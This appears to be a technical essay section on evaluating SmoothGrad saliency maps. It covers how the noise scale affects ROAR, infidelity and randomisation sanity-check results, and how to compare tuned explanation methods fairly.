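Ranking pixels by the absolute value of the SmoothGrad average would test the explanation, but the benchmark's results table doesn't include that ranking. Squaring a single gradient ranks pixels by the gradient's size alone, and this did only slightly better than random. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) uses the name SmoothGrad-Squared for the square of the finished average, which would give the missing ranking. Hooker and colleagues square each gradient before averaging, so results for the two versions aren't interchangeable.

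### How far the ROAR result reaches

Hooker and colleagues used 15 samples per map, didn't report σ, and tried no other settings. Their result therefore shows that signed SmoothGrad ranks pixels badly for removal at one unknown noise scale, not that SmoothGrad is worse than random in general. The low sample count alone is not a good reason to dismiss the result, because more samples wouldn't fix a problem with the sign.

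SmoothGrad-Squared's success must depend partly on σ. With no noise, it becomes the squared vanilla gradient, which barely beats a random ranking in the same benchmark. Its large advantage therefore appears somewhere between zero and the benchmark's unknown σ. The advantage held on three datasets and for three underlying methods, which suggests that a modest change in σ wouldn't erase it, but we can't tell from the benchmark whether 5 percent noise would be enough.

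A full sweep of five noise scales and three sample counts would require training 375 networks per dataset, because each of the 15 settings needs 25 (five removal levels with five runs each). A smaller experiment could use one network per setting, trained on Birdsnap with 90 percent of the pixels removed, for a total of 15. One run per setting could be enough because the variation between runs on Birdsnap was small compared with the gaps in the table.

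### Metrics that prefer a particular σ

In the earlier measurements, smoothness and most stability scores improved with more noise, while distance from the vanilla gradient was smallest with none. The choice of metric can therefore make a higher or lower σ look better, and a metric's name doesn't always make clear which σ it will favor. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found papers using the same word for different quantities and different words for the same quantity. It uses "fidelity" for how well an explanation captures the model's decision process, whereas Ye and Farnia use it for closeness to the vanilla gradient.

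Infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts changes in the class score, has a less obvious preference. Suppose the test changes the image by Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ. Expanding the square in the definition of infidelity gives

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi) = \tau^2\,\left\|\Phi - \nabla S_{c,\tau}(x)\right\|^2 + \text{terms that do not depend on } \Phi$$

where ∇S_{c,τ} is the SmoothGrad map with noise scale τ and unlimited samples. The metric therefore measures the distance to SmoothGrad at its own noise scale, and the best σ is exactly τ. With few samples, a somewhat smaller σ may score better because it usually leaves less Monte Carlo error.

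The table illustrates the effect for the slow sine wave from earlier, which completes one cycle between black and white. It shows how far each map's value is from the value that scores best on the metric, as a fraction of the noise-free slope at the steepest point.

| Map | Metric with τ = 0.02 | Metric with τ = 0.1 | Metric with τ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
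| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0 |

Each of the three maps ranks first under a different version of the metric, although the network and the image are the same. If someone tunes σ by this kind of infidelity, their choice of τ determines which σ they select.

The noise scale that minimises infidelity can depend on how the metric perturbs the image. Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity by turning MNIST digits into noisy black images, so the noise scale that minimised it may not do so when the perturbations are small changes around the digit.

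### Noise as a choice of neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a general reason for these reversals. They describe eight explanation methods as ways of fitting a simple model to a complicated one over a chosen set of nearby inputs. SmoothGrad fits a linear model whose weights w match the network's gradients as closely as possible:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\left\|\nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon) - w\right\|^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon)\right]$$

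σ sets the size of SmoothGrad's neighbourhood. LIME's neighbourhood consists of inputs with some features switched off, and Integrated Gradients uses scaled-down copies of the input. On this view, it makes no sense to ask for the best σ before specifying which inputs the explanation should cover.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. For any explanation that works well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d. They prove this by finding the input where the explanation's error is largest and constructing a neighbourhood that extends from the original input to that point.

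The theorem has limited practical force because the new neighbourhood can consist mostly of images that no camera would produce. It also concerns an explanation's own worst error, so it doesn't rule out one method beating another in every neighbourhood a user cares about. For SmoothGrad, the formula above shows more directly that the ranking can depend on the neighbourhood. Each σ gives the best fit for its own neighbourhood, so if two noise scales produce different maps, each map fits better than the other in the neighbourhood set by its own σ.

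Han and colleagues compared explanation methods on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. They disturbed the features that each method ranked lowest, which should change the prediction little if the ranking is good. SmoothGrad and the vanilla gradient did best when the disturbance was Gaussian noise, while LIME, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and two other methods did best when the test set the features to zero. The same pattern held on a home loan dataset.

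Much of that reversal probably comes from multiplying by the input. In a linear model with weight w, setting a feature from x to 0 changes the prediction by w·x, while adding noise changes it by w times the noise. The zeroing test therefore favors methods that estimate w·x, and the noise test favors those that estimate w. Image deletion tests also set pixels to a constant, which may put SmoothGrad at a disadvantage at any σ. The experiment compared kinds of perturbation, so it doesn't show how much the ranking changes between 10 and 20 percent noise.

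Their rule for choosing a method doesn't determine σ either. The rule is that the method should recover a linear model exactly, and SmoothGrad does so at every noise scale because a linear model's gradient is constant. VarGrad, one of the two methods that did well in ROAR, would return a blank map for the same model, since a constant gradient has no variance. ROAR evidently measures something other than a good linear fit.

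Even a good fit may give the user little information. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much a user who already knows the prediction learns about the model from an explanation. It finds that common methods aren't informative under weak assumptions about the model, but are if the model is robust or simple. This agrees with Bansal and colleagues' results, where the scores for robust networks depended far less on n.

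### Randomisation tests

Randomisation tests check whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the maps before and after. If a map stays the same, it doesn't depend on the learned weights. They also repeated the test one layer at a time and ran a version with random labels, in which SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially.

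In their summary, Adebayo and colleagues list only the vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM as passing their sanity checks. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) interprets the published maps as a pass for SmoothGrad too, but notes that they end up looking like the output of a noisy edge detector instead of pure noise. Adebayo and colleagues show how this can happen even with random weights. In a network with one small convolutional filter, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are on. The pattern of active ReLUs is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge.

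This small model also suggests that edges may fade as σ grows. Noise replaces each ReLU's on or off state with the probability that it is on. As σ increases, these probabilities all approach one half, and the gradient becomes the same everywhere. A display that rescales each map could still make the faint edges visible. Deep networks may behave differently, and *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* leaves this question open.

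A low sample count can make the test too easy to pass. If the noise variance ratio k is 50, two 50-sample maps from the same unchanged network have a cosine similarity of only 0.5. A similarity of 0.4 after randomising the weights would look like a large drop from 1, but most of that drop would be Monte Carlo error. The baseline should instead be the similarity between two maps from the original network made with different seeds.

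Randomising the weights may also change k. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad was sensitive to random weights. It suggests that randomisation makes the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, 50 samples could be enough for the trained network but too few for the randomised one.

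*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) addresses parts of this problem with two revised versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), which the group examined again in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the result, and Efficient MPRT measures how much more complex a map becomes after complete randomisation. Efficient MPRT doesn't compare two maps for similarity, but the sample count n probably still affects its result, because Monte Carlo error makes the original map more complex too, which leaves less room for a rise.

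Whether a method passes the randomisation test also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. The vanilla gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed on these tasks, although Guided Backpropagation had failed the original test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* reports that randomisation tests and faithfulness measures rank explanation methods differently, and warns against using randomisation as the main criterion for choosing a method. Passing is a minimum requirement and can't show that one σ is better than another.

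### Tuned methods against a default

Researchers often tune a new method's settings but run SmoothGrad at 10, 15 or 20 percent noise, so part of any advantage may come from the tuning. This applies to several of the adaptive methods in the previous section, whose comparisons leave out SmoothGrad at a lower noise level or with the same number of samples.

Choosing SmoothGrad's sample count separately for each image can improve its deletion score by luck alone. Suppose a program made maps of each image at five sample counts and kept the one with the lowest (best) score. With the typical spread of 0.045 in Bansal and colleagues' results, that score would be about 0.05 below the average even if no sample count were better than another. SmoothGrad's score on the ResNet-50 would fall from 0.234 to about 0.18, which matches LIME's. Choosing one setting for the whole dataset carries much less of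 this risk, because random differences between images mostly cancel before the choice.

Comparisons can also favor SmoothGrad. The 2019 *Full-Gradient* paper used ROAR on CIFAR-100 and chose SmoothGrad-Squared as a competitor because it was among the best methods on ROAR. That earlier result came from a single setting of σ, on larger images and a different network, so it doesn't establish whether the same σ suited CIFAR-100.

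Fair tuning is easier on a benchmark where the correct explanation is known. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses questions about computer-generated scenes, and each question determines which objects matter. Researchers could tune every method on one part of such a dataset and compare the methods on the rest.

A fair comparison would give each method the same number of gradient computations and the same number of settings to try. It would choose the metric before tuning, select one setting per method on a separate set of images, and use fresh noise for the final scores. Plotting SmoothGrad's score against σ would then show whether its rank depends on the default σ. If the competing method outperforms SmoothGrad at every σ plotted, the ranking holds across that range for that metric and dataset. If the ranking changes at some σ, the paper should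 report that value.
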